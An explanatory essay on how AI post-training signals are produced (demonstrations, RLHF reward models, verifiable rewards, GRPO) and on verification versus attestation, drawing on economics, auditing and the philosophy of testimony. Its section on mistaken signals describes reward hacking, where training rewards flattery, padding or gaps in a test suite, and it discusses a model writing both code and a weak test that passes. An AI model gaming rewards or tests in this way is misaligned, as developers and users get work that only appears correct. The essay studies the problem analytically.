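# Verification and attestation as grounds for trusting AI training signals

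## Where training signals come from

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine which token comes next. Developers set these parameters in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters further so that the model answers questions and solves problems, and they need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A training signal is any label, rating, demonstration or reward that changes a model's behaviour in training.

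A developer can trust a training signal on the grounds of verification or attestation. Verification confirms the signal with a procedure that anyone can rerun, such as a unit test for code. Attestation relies on an identifiable party to vouch for the signal, such as a doctor who signs off on an answer. Which ground is available depends on how the signal was produced.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what post-training adds by comparing how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which Meta only pretrained, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

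Two invented questions show where the signal comes from under each method. The first is an arithmetic problem. If a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils away, how many remain? The answer is 79. The second comes from a patient who asks, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Warfarin is a blood thinner and ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so a good reply warns against the combination and sends the patient to a pharmacist or doctor. But thousands of different replies would do that well, and thousands more would have flaws that only a clinician would notice.

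### Imitation

The simplest signal is a demonstration, in which someone writes a good answer and the model learns to reproduce it. Training uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on question-and-answer pairs, and each update makes the tokens of the written answer slightly more probable.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later assistants, began this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Nothing in the procedure tests what the contractors write. For the pencil question, a contractor would write out 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 5 = 79. For the warfarin question, a contractor would write the advice, and the model would learn it as written, even if it was unsound.

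Developers now generate most demonstration data with other models. According to Lambert, the roughly one million examples in Tülu 3 came mainly from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

### Ratings and the reward model

Imitation gives the model a specific text to copy but no examples of what to avoid. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer, the answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely.

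Having a person assign every reward would be impractically slow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to train some quite complex new behaviours.

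For language models the same idea works as follows. Labelers see several answers to one prompt and rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. It is usually a language model refitted to put out a single score instead of text. The standard version assumes that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

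P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices. Since the probabilities depend only on the gap between scores, a score of 4 on its own does not mean that a response is correct, or even good.

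Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model. They then ran reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, where the reward model alone produced the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked well enough that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

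For the pencil question, the reward begins with a labeler who may do the sum and ranks 79 above 81. The reward model generalises from many such choices and may score a new answer without redoing the arithmetic. For warfarin, the labeler favours whichever reply seems better, and the reward model learns whatever features the favoured replies share. If labelers without medical training like warm, well-organised replies, the model will reward warmth and organisation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

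A model can stand in for the people here too. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and the developers kept only the pairs whose average scores clearly differed. In a pipeline like that, the reward for answering a general question, such as the one about warfarin, would come from one model's prediction of how another model would judge the answer.

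### Verifiable rewards

The pencil problem needs none of this machinery, because the answer is 79 and a short program can compare a model's final number with a stored 79. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this kind of check. A checker (the program that scores an output) compares the output with a reference answer, which may be a stored number, a suite of tests or a formal statement, and the result is the reward.

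In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the RLHF setup but replaced the reward model with a program that checks responses. For school arithmetic, the program extracts the last number in the response and gives a reward of 10 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if it does not. Their training set had 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematical, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. As in RLHF, training also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which discourages increases in reward that damage the model's general abilities. Adding a reward model's score to the program's reward made performance noisier, and Lambert and colleagues advised against it.

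DeepSeek used the same kind of signal on a much larger scale. In the training that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the model had to give mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find each answer and compare it with the correct one. A compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. A second reward, weighted equally, depended only on whether the model used the required format to separate its reasoning from its answer.

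The warfarin question has no stored answer like the pencil problem's 79. A developer could turn it into a multiple-choice item and store the correct letter, but the checker would then score the choice of letter, not the advice a patient would read. More commonly, developers use a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria such as "warns of bleeding" or "advises speaking to a pharmacist", and a language model acting as judge applies it to each reply. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift in post-training from deterministic checkers to such judges in fields where no ground truth is defined, and its datasets include the medical benchmark HealthBench. The score is still produced automatically, as it is for the pencil problem, but it depends on somebody's view of what a good reply contains and a model's judgment of whether this reply contains it.

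*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the three methods by what they teach. Imitation teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgement as scored by a program. Most developers combine them.

### Scoring a group of answers

A reward of 1 or 0 on a single answer is a poor guide to how far to change the model, because the model earns a 1 on an easy question almost every time. Many developers therefore sample several answers to the same question and score each one relative to the group. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

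DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to the pencil problem reach 79 and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes every token in the correct answers somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely, within limits on the size of each update.

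If only 1 of the 16 succeeds, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation is the same when the rewards come from a judge or a reward model. If it scores sixteen replies about warfarin, those with above-average scores get positive advantages.

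GRPO assigns credit to the whole response. A response that reached 79 through muddled reasoning has the same advantage as one that reasoned clearly, because DeepSeek based the reward for correctness on the final answer and did not constrain the reasoning before it. Instead of GRPO, Lambert and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm in which a separate model provides the baseline by estimating how much reward to expect.

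### Mistaken signals and reward hacking

A checker can reject a correct output (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives an example of how false negatives arise, in which a checker that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. A false positive occurs, for example, when a faulty program happens to pass every test in the suite. In training, a false positive rewards the model for an output that failed the intended task.

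Both terms depend on what the developer intended. A response to the pencil problem might make two errors that cancel out and still reach 79. The checker was right to accept it if the developer wanted a correct final number, but Gupta and Joshi would count it as a false positive if the developer wanted sound reasoning. The terms are harder to apply to the warfarin question, because clinicians may disagree about which replies are right.

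Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward in a way the developer did not intend. The model need not intend this either, because the algorithm strengthens whatever earned reward, including flattery, padding or exploiting a gap in a test suite. DeepSeek's developers kept learned reward models out of their mathematics and coding training because they had observed that such models are susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. They had to use such models for general questions, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. The problem can also occur when a program checks the output. Lambert and colleagues saw over-optimisation, their word for the milder end of reward hacking, on instructions whose constraints a program was testing.

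Misreading an answer does more damage in a training run than in an exam, where it produces one wrong mark. This is partly because a training run scores so many answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's two reasoning models, was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions a step and 16 answers a question, or about 5.3 million scored answers. The run went through its questions about 1.6 times, so one wrong reference answer would have determined the scores of about 26 responses on average.

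Errors in a training signal grow mainly through feedback. A rewarded output becomes more probable, so it appears more often in the next round of samples, where the same checker rewards it again. As an invented example, if a bad habit appears in 1 answer in 100 and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1, it will appear in more than half of all answers after 50 rounds, though real training is less regular. False negatives have the opposite effect. If the checker rejects a correct answer because its format is unexpected, that answer gets the same negative advantage as the wrong ones and becomes less probable. Every user then receives a model with whatever habits it learned in training.

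Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. But random errors give the model no pattern to repeat, and their survey finds that such errors mostly slow learning.

### How verifiable rewards spread

Researchers first rewarded models for matching known answers only to improve their mathematics. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and made the method one stage of a general training recipe. DeepSeek-R1 made it widely known in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from a base model without demonstrations, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. In May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) listed a series of replications, most of which used GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format.

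In 2026 the method is ordinary practice. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for post-training large reasoning models, and Gupta and Joshi write that it underpins most open ones. Developers may choose it for practical reasons. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check every prompt in the language model's reinforcement learning data, so its developers didn't need a reward model, which would have added noise. It is harder to say how much the leading commercial systems rely on such checks rather than reward models because, as Lambert notes, the companies behind the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

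## What verification and attestation mean

Even a verifiable reward may rest partly on a person's word, because someone chose the reference answer and someone decided that matching it was the goal. Distinguishing verification from attestation requires exact definitions of both.

Verifying a claim means establishing it by a procedure that others can rerun and that gives the same result no matter who runs it. For example, anyone can verify that 7 × 12 − 5 is 79 by redoing the arithmetic. Others can also taste and score a wine, but that isn't verification because the score depends on the taster.

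Attestation is a statement by an identifiable party that something is true, offered as a reason for others to rely on it. If a pharmacist approves a reply about warfarin and ibuprofen under her own name, she is the attestor, and the developer who trains on her approval is the relying party. An organisation can also be an attestor, as when a labelling company vouches for ratings from workers whose names the developer never learns.

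### Two tests

A check passes the rerun test if a sceptic can repeat it and reach the verdict without trusting whoever ran it first. Anyone who doubts that 79 pencils remain can redo the sum. A sceptic can also read the reply the pharmacist approved, but cannot reach a verdict on it without knowing the drugs. Asking another pharmacist would mean trusting that pharmacist instead, and looking the drugs up in a reference book would mean trusting its editors.

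The substitution test asks whether the signal would lose force if an unknown person had issued it. A stranger's claim that 84 − 5 = 79 is as good as a mathematician's. A stranger's approval of medical advice is worth much less than a pharmacist's, because her training was the reason to rely on it. (Why anyone's word should count as a reason is a question for theories of testimony.)

Both tests concern the ground for relying on a claim, and a claim can be false on either ground. Suppose someone mistyped the stored answer to the pencil problem as 81 instead of 79. Everyone who reran the checker would see it reject 79, so the procedure would pass the rerun test while penalising every correct answer. Meanwhile, the pharmacist might be right about every reply she reads. Verification has the advantage that a sceptic can find the mistyped answer alone by redoing the sum. A mistake by the pharmacist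 may stay hidden until someone with similar training checks her work.

### Hard and soft information

Economists similarly distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard, or verifiable, information is information a court or a contract can use, while soft information is information only the informed party can assert. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives insurance as an example. A person can insure against rain, because a court can establish whether it rained, but not against feeling discouraged.

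*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about his product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any. Milgrom suggested that the salesman might be unable to misreport because the buyer could verify the facts in a product demonstration, or because of truth-in-advertising laws. Only the demonstration is verification in the strict sense. Under the law, the buyer still relies on the salesman's word, but lying carries a penalty, so the law strengthens an attestation. Milgrom's model can treat the two alike because either one prevents false reports.

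Under this limit, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that bears on the purchase. He can always disclose all the facts, so he never chooses a report that makes the buyer think worse of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's estimate of quality is therefore never too low. A buyer who allows for the salesman's motives is also right on average, so the estimate is never too high either. Such a buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds.

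Milgrom acknowledged that this takes verifiability to an extreme, since the buyer must be able to verify even the salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones.

*Evidence disclosure and verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2004) starts from the premise that courts act on the evidence the parties present, not on the facts themselves. Whether a fact is verifiable therefore depends on which documents, including testimony and objects, exist and who has a reason to produce them. A document is "hard evidence" if it exists in some states of the world but not in others, and "cheap" if it is available in all of them.

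Their example is a debtor who may or may not have repaid a creditor. If she has paid, she can produce a cancelled cheque or the creditor's receipt. If she has not, the creditor can produce a bank notice that her cheque bounced. Whether or not she paid, she can easily find a friend to testify that she did, and the creditor can easily find a colleague to testify that she did not.

In this model, documents that the parties can produce whether or not the debtor has paid cannot affect what the court orders. If the parties hold the same documents in both cases, they face the same choices with the same payoffs. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the dispute must then end the same way. Even evidence that exists in only one case helps only if the right party holds it. A contract can leave the debtor better off for having paid if she holds a document that exists only when she has paid, or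 if the creditor holds one that exists only when she has not. If the only document were proof of non-payment and she alone held it, she would never show it to the court.

In *Are cheap talk and hard evidence both needed in the courtroom?*, Bond (2006) found an exception. Cheap talk does widen what a contract can achieve if the court can impose outcomes that leave both parties worse off than necessary.

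The same reasoning applies to training, where the two states are that an output is right or that it is wrong. If a correct program and a faulty one both pass a weak test suite, the pass, like the friend's testimony, is available in either state and so does not show whether the program is correct. The same is true of approval from a rater who approves everything. A labelling company that alone knows its raters disagreed has hard evidence, but it may have little reason to disclose it.

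The distinction between hard and soft information differs from the one between verification and attestation, because a person's attestation can be hard evidence if they would have made it only if it were true. The debtor's receipt is hard evidence because the creditor would not have signed it unless the debtor had paid. It is also an attestation, since it proves payment only because the creditor signed it, and a stranger's receipt would prove nothing. Soft disclosures include forecasts and unaudited statements, and Bertomeu and Marinovic concluded in *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information* that certain soft disclosures may contain as much information as hard ones.

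Putting a number on an opinion does not make it hard information. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, a survey of how finance distinguishes hard from soft information, point out that a lender could always construct an index of borrowers' honesty. For the index to be hard, "Your interpretation of a 3 must be the same as mine." Soft information includes who collected it and under what circumstances, which a number alone leaves out.

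Liberti and Petersen's historical example is the American credit agency of the nineteenth century. Merchants had lent to customers they knew, but better transport and communication let them sell to distant strangers. The agencies gathered opinions from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and condensed them into two scores, one for net worth and one for ability and willingness to repay. A merchant could then act on the scores without meeting the customer. Liberti and Petersen call condensing opinions in this way "hardening" and note that it loses some information. Training a reward model on raters' rankings is similar, because the resulting score is easy to compute and pass on but still summarises opinions.

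Figures that look like hard information can also mislead when the person who enters them has a stake in the result. The working paper *Loan officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines loans that depended only on hard information and were handled by officers with incentives to lend in volume. The officers entered applications repeatedly to get them over the cut-off, and loans that had been entered more times were more likely to default.

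Whether information is hard depends on its reader as well. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, take the case of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A mathematician with time and interest can work through the proof. A reader with one minute has to judge the author's ability and motives instead, so the proof is soft information for that reader. In their model, the probability that the receiver absorbs the sender's information is

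p = x × y

where x is the sender's effort to explain and y is the receiver's effort to understand. Efforts of 0.8 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.4, and if either party makes no effort the probability is zero.

Trust can therefore discourage explanation. Suppose the receiver would approve a proposal without an explanation, and the sender does not know whether the details would suit him. Explaining them can only lead him to reject it, so she explains nothing. For the same reason, a developer who trusts a labelling company may receive labels with no explanation.

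The result of the rerun test therefore depends on who the sceptic is. If a specialist needs a week to check a proof and the developer has only an hour, the developer is relying on the specialist's word.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to write a program that totals a shopping basket, and the contractor also writes the unit test. Her test checks only that the program returns a number, which anyone can verify by rerunning it. But the developer wants the totals to be right, and for that can rely only on the contractor's choice of test. A pass would be stronger evidence if someone with no stake in the program had written the test. The contractor is in much the same position as Milgrom's salesman when he can report only a few facts, and a sceptical developer would assume that the program fails on the cases she left out. The same caution applies when a model writes both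 the code and the test.

When five raters agree, a developer can verify the agreement by counting, but rerunning the judgement means putting the same reply to five other people. If the question is whether the reply is in French, any five people who know French will give the same answer, so their agreement comes close to verification. If the question is whether advice about warfarin is sound, the verdict depends on who the raters are, since five people without medical training might approve a friendly reply that omits the risk of bleeding, while five pharmacists would reject it.

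The Overcoming Bias post describes verifiability as partly social, because people tend to treat information as verifiable when many sources confidently give the same answer. Sources sometimes agree because each has looked at the facts, but they may also be coordinating on an answer that someone wants to hear, or be afraid of punishment for contradicting it. Raters may have a reason to coordinate if their employer drops people who often disagree with the majority.

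Suppose a model acting as judge scores a reply 8 out of 10. If the model's parameters are public and its settings remove random variation, anyone should be able to rerun it and get the same score. This verifies that the model gives the reply an 8, but not that the reply deserves it. The substitution test shows the difference, because the same score from an unknown model would be little reason to think the reply deserves an 8. A developer who uses the judge relies on whoever recommends it and on their evidence that it is accurate.

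A signed log also combines verification and attestation. A hospital might record which clinician approved each reply and digitally sign each entry. The signature is a string computed from the entry and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the entry since. But the signature can't establish that the clinician read the reply before approving it. If the key belonged to an unknown person, the signature would still verify, but the log would be worth very little.

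The two tests usually agree on whether a claim rests on verification or attestation, but they give different answers when a rater reports her own preference. If she says she prefers reply A to reply B, she is the authority on that preference, and nobody else can rerun the procedure, because another rater would report his own preference. The developer could show her the same pair again, but that would only test whether her answer is stable.

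Yet the user need not be known for her preference to count. A developer who wants to learn what users like can give an unknown user's preference as much weight as a famous one's, as an opinion poll does. It does matter that she speaks for herself, because someone else's word that she prefers A is weaker evidence than her own. She is also an authority only on her own preference. If the developer treats her choice as evidence that reply A is medically sound, the developer is relying on her for a claim she may know nothing about.

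### Splitting a signal into checked and vouched parts

Most signals in real training are composites of this kind. An analyst can split one by listing the smaller claims that connect the recorded score to the claim the relying party needs, then applying both tests to each. Where a sceptic cannot rerun the procedure, the analyst names the person or organisation whose word the relying party has to trust instead.

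A judge model might give a reply to the warfarin question 7 out of 10 points on a rubric written by clinicians whom a labelling company hired. The developer needs to know whether the reply would serve a patient well.

| Claim | What a sceptic can rerun | Whose word remains |
|---|---|---|
| The points add up to 7 | The addition | Nobody's |
| The judge model awarded these points | The judge, with the same model, instructions and settings | Nobody's, if the sceptic has access to the model; otherwise the developer's |
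| The reply meets the criteria that the judge marked as met | Simple criteria, such as a limit on length | Whoever vouches for the judge's accuracy |
| The authors of the rubric are clinicians | A search of a professional register | The company that hired them and the body that keeps the register |
| These criteria make a reply good for patients | Very little | The clinicians' |

The table separates problems that need different remedies. A developer who doubts the criteria needs other clinicians to review them, because rerunning the judge, however many times, gives no further reason to trust the criteria. If the doubt is about the judge, the developer needs an audit, in which clinicians mark a sample of replies themselves and compare their marks with the judge's.

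Converting a vouched part into a checked one can change the claim. For example, a developer could replace the judge's decision on "warns of bleeding" with a program that searches for the word "bleeding". Anyone could rerun the search, but its result would be less useful, because it would also accept a reply that said bleeding was nothing to worry about.

There is less to vouch for in the pencil problem because a sceptic can recompute the stored answer and rerun the comparison with it. What remains is mainly the developer's decision that training should reward a correct final number.

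### The same words in other fields

Accountants use "attest" for work that can involve extensive checking. *AT Section 101*, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), applies when a public accountant reports on a subject, or an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. The report can follow an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures.

These reports offer very different levels of support. An examination aims for reasonable assurance, measured against stated criteria, according to the practitioners' guide *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. A review gives only limited assurance, as the US Government Accountability Office explains in *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*. Agreed-upon procedures give no opinion or conclusion. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the accountant reports the procedures and findings,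 and only the parties who agreed on the procedures may use the report.

An auditor's attestation thus involves both checking records and vouching for the result to people who usually cannot inspect those records. A report on agreed-upon procedures comes closest to verification, since a reader with access to the same records could repeat many of the steps.

The word "verifier" can be confusing because it is used in both hardware attestation and machine learning. In hardware attestation, a device issues a signed report on the code and state it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for the field. It calls the device the Attester. The Attester sends evidence about itself to a Verifier, which appraises the evidence against a policy and vouches for the result to a Relying Party. The paper compares one version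 of this arrangement to a passport office, which examines a citizen's papers and issues a passport that an immigration desk relies on. Some machine-learning papers also use "verifier" for a program that scores outputs in training, but "checker" is a clearer name for that program.

"Verification" has two meanings in AI governance. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager (2025) distinguished between checking whether one has built one's own system correctly and confirming the properties of a system that somebody else controls. He was particularly concerned with the second. When researchers discover how to make AI safer at a given level of performance, competing developers may use the discovery to increase performance and give up some of the safety. Verification might prevent this by assuring each developer that the others are holding back. The process often begins with an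 attestation, in which one developer claims that its system has a certain property, and the others look for something they can check for themselves.

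## Why a person's word can be a reason to believe

Most people who rely on a pharmacist's training have never examined it and take it on someone's word. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, which includes anything one person tells another, in court or out of it. Attestation is one form of testimony. Philosophers disagree about why a speaker's word gives the hearer a reason to believe, and therefore about what an attestor adds to a track record of being right.

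The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of someone who asks a stranger the way to a petrol station. The stranger might be lying or mistaken, and the person asking knows nothing about her and can't easily check her answer. Yet people accept such answers all the time, and it seems reasonable that they do.

### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

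David Hume gave the reductionist answer in 1748. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes, he traced trust in testimony to "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". On this view, the person asking for directions is entitled to infer that the petrol station is probably where the stranger says it is, because people like her have generally been reliable about such things. Her word is a reason to believe her only to the extent that the hearer has other evidence that such testimony tends to be true.

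Thomas Reid objected in 1764 that children trust people before they have any such evidence. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in childhood. He concluded that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, without needing prior proof. Modern anti-reductionists hold that testimony in itself gives warrant, meaning whatever makes a belief well founded enough to count towards knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless there is a special reason to object.

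Critics of the default rule say it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey, who also criticises reductionism, imagines that an alien drops what looks like a diary in English about events on its home planet. The finder has no reason to think that the language is English or that the author was not being ironic, so Lackey concludes that believing the diary would be unjustified. An anti-reductionist can reply with a parallel case about perception, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Someone transported to a strange place sees objects through what looks like a window. She has no evidence that it isn't a screen showing a distant scene, yet she seems entitled to trust her eyes. If perception needs no such evidence, it is unclear why testimony should.

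Reductionists can answer that people, unlike physical objects, can choose to lie. The philosopher Peter Graham replies that if free will made speakers unpredictable, a speaker's past honesty would be no guide to her honesty today, and the reductionist's own inference would fail. If speakers are predictable despite having free will, their freedom is no reason to demand more of testimony than of perception.

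The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Few philosophers now require a hearer to have a full record of past cases, as Hume's account seems to. Many anti-reductionists accept that hearers should watch for signs of dishonesty and learn whom to doubt, such as the proverbial used-car salesman. The two sides differ most over speakers about whom the hearer has no evidence either way.

### The assurance view

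A third account, the assurance view, gives a central role to the speaker's willingness to answer for what she says, which the other two accounts do not. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, explains its appeal with an example in which a friend called Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If someone challenges Nickel, he can say that Frost told him instead of searching the catalogue, which passes the burden of justifying the claim to Frost.

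The view's main defenders describe the speaker's act in slightly different ways. According to Maitra and Nolan's summary in *Why Take Our Word For It?* (2008), Angus Ross holds that the speaker offers a guarantee, Richard Moran that she offers an assurance, and Edward Hinchman that she invites the hearer to trust her. All three think that she takes on part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief. She would not take on this responsibility if she merely pointed to a cockatoo on the balcony, because the hearer would be relying on his own eyes.

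Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, supports this with the example of a woman who tells a man that it is noon. She has no cause for offence if he doubts her watch, but he slights her if he gives her word no weight at all, because he has turned down her invitation to trust her. Someone who merely overheard her would not slight her by giving her word no weight. If the man accepts the invitation and someone else challenges him about the time, he is entitled to hold the woman accountable for producing a reason, and to criticise her for misleading him if she has none.

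Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, develops a line of thought from Ross into the best-known argument for the view. It has six steps:

1. A speaker who tells someone something does so deliberately, intending the hearer to believe it.
2. Evidence normally loses its value when people learn that someone produced it deliberately to make them believe something. Moran's examples include a footprint and a cigarette butt left in an ashtray.
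3. So if a speaker's words were only evidence, a hearer who recognised her intention should regard them as "doctored evidence".
4. But hearers who recognise that intention still believe speakers and learn from them.
5. What the speaker adds by telling is that she openly and freely assumes responsibility for the truth of her statement. This gives the hearer a right to complain if it is false.
6. The hearer's reason to believe therefore comes from the responsibility she has assumed, and it differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

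In a passage quoted by Schmitt in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran says that the quality of this reason depends on the speaker's sincerity and on "his having discharged his epistemic responsibilities with respect to the belief in question". The speaker must mean what he says and have taken proper care to find out whether it is true. Moran adds that both parties must assume that the speaker has the relevant knowledge and is trustworthy and reliable. These conditions may be matters of evidence, but he argues that they become relevant only once the speaker has made an assertion. For example, an actor who says on stage that the theatre is on fire is not asserting it, so his honesty in private life is no reason to leave.

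The step from deliberately produced evidence to doctored evidence is open to doubt. In a review of Moran's later book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Graham argued that the examples work only because readers imagine someone planting the evidence to mislead. People also produce evidence to help others. If a hiker stamps footprints into the snow for her friends to follow, learning that she did it on purpose gives them no reason to distrust the trail. *On the alleged perversity of the evidential view of testimony* likewise finds no reason to think that testimony is weaker evidence because it is deliberate. Without the step from deliberate to doctored, the argument doesn't rule out that a speaker's word is a kind of evidence, though it may still be true that the speaker takes responsibility for it.

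### Whether responsibility makes a claim likelier to be true

The main objection is that taking responsibility for a claim does not make it true. Nickel borrows an example in which Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible and Serena assures him that they are. Henrik cannot check without taking a bite. Nickel points out that her assurance alone leaves him no better placed to know, because she could be lying, careless or incompetent.

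Schmitt states the objection by distinguishing practical from epistemic reasons. A practical reason to trust Serena might be that refusing would hurt her feelings. An epistemic reason must help justify the belief that the leftovers are edible. Schmitt grants that an assurance can give Henrik a practical reason, but denies that either the assurance or Henrik's acceptance of it is enough to give him an epistemic one. He credits Lackey with making similar objections in 2008.

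Moran's comparison between assuring and promising does not remove the difficulty. If a speaker carelessly promises a listener that she will weed a garden, the promise still binds her and he still has good reason to rely on it. If she carelessly assures him that it rained in Portland, then by Moran's own account she has not given him a good reason to believe it. Schmitt concludes that the analogy lends little support to Moran's view. Maitra and Nolan add that guarantees and promises seem out of place when the speaker has no control over the outcome. In these examples, the speaker can control whether she weeds the garden but not whether it rained.

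Moran's concession also helps the critics, because if Serena's honesty and care determine whether Henrik has a good reason, her assurance may seem unnecessary. One reply is that giving her assurance makes Serena more careful. A speaker who expects others to hold her to account has a motive to say only what she can justify, and a hearer who knows this has some reason to think her more reliable. Experiments are needed to test whether people do judge better when they are accountable.

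Graham reads Moran's account similarly. On his reading, the hearer reasons that the speaker would be unlikely to expose herself to complaint without a good argument for her claim. This would also explain why people can learn from conversations they overhear. An eavesdropper can rely on the speaker's exposure to complaint even though he has no right to complain himself. Similarly, only the police can enforce a speed limit, but the penalties give every driver a reason to expect others to obey it.

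If responsibility supports belief in this way, however, it does so as evidence about the speaker. Maitra and Nolan accept that conclusion. On their alternative, the Staking View, a speaker stakes her reputation on the truth of what she says, and the hearer treats the stake as evidence. They also question how much responsibility passes to a speaker merely because she told someone something. In their example, Irene directs a driver down a supposed shortcut that Betsy told her about, and they get lost. "Betsy told me" is a poor defence if the driver has no reason to trust Betsy. Irene has a much better defence if she can add that Betsy has always given her good directions.

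Nickel illustrates another of Hinchman's replies by imagining that Henrik has a device that can read Serena's beliefs. The device shows that she thinks the leftovers are edible. But Henrik has recently had food poisoning, so he may need a stricter standard than hers. When Serena gives him an assurance, she undertakes to meet his needs as well as report her own belief. An assurance can therefore be worth more than a reading of the speaker's mind. Even so, Henrik benefits only if Serena has applied his standard, and her undertaking to do so doesn't guarantee that she has.

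The objection therefore defeats the claim that responsibility alone makes a belief better founded, but it does not affect the assurance theorists' account of what speakers owe their hearers, including the duty to give reasons when challenged.

### How experts depend on one another

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that even experts cannot avoid depending on other people's word by checking the facts themselves. He began with a layman who has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig held that this makes the layman's belief rational, even if the layman could not understand the expert's reasons.

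On Hardwig's account, the layman's reasons show only that the expert has done the necessary inquiry and are not evidence for the claim itself. Learning that the expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim, and a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has that evidence. Hardwig acknowledged that other philosophers might use "evidence" more broadly, but his main point holds either way because the layman's reasons still depend on the expert's.

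A layman can ask other experts whether an expert is any good, but then he is relying on them. He can also refuse to defer if he has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Otherwise, Hardwig thought, he should defer even if his own objection still seems good to him, because he is less able than the expert to judge whether it matters.

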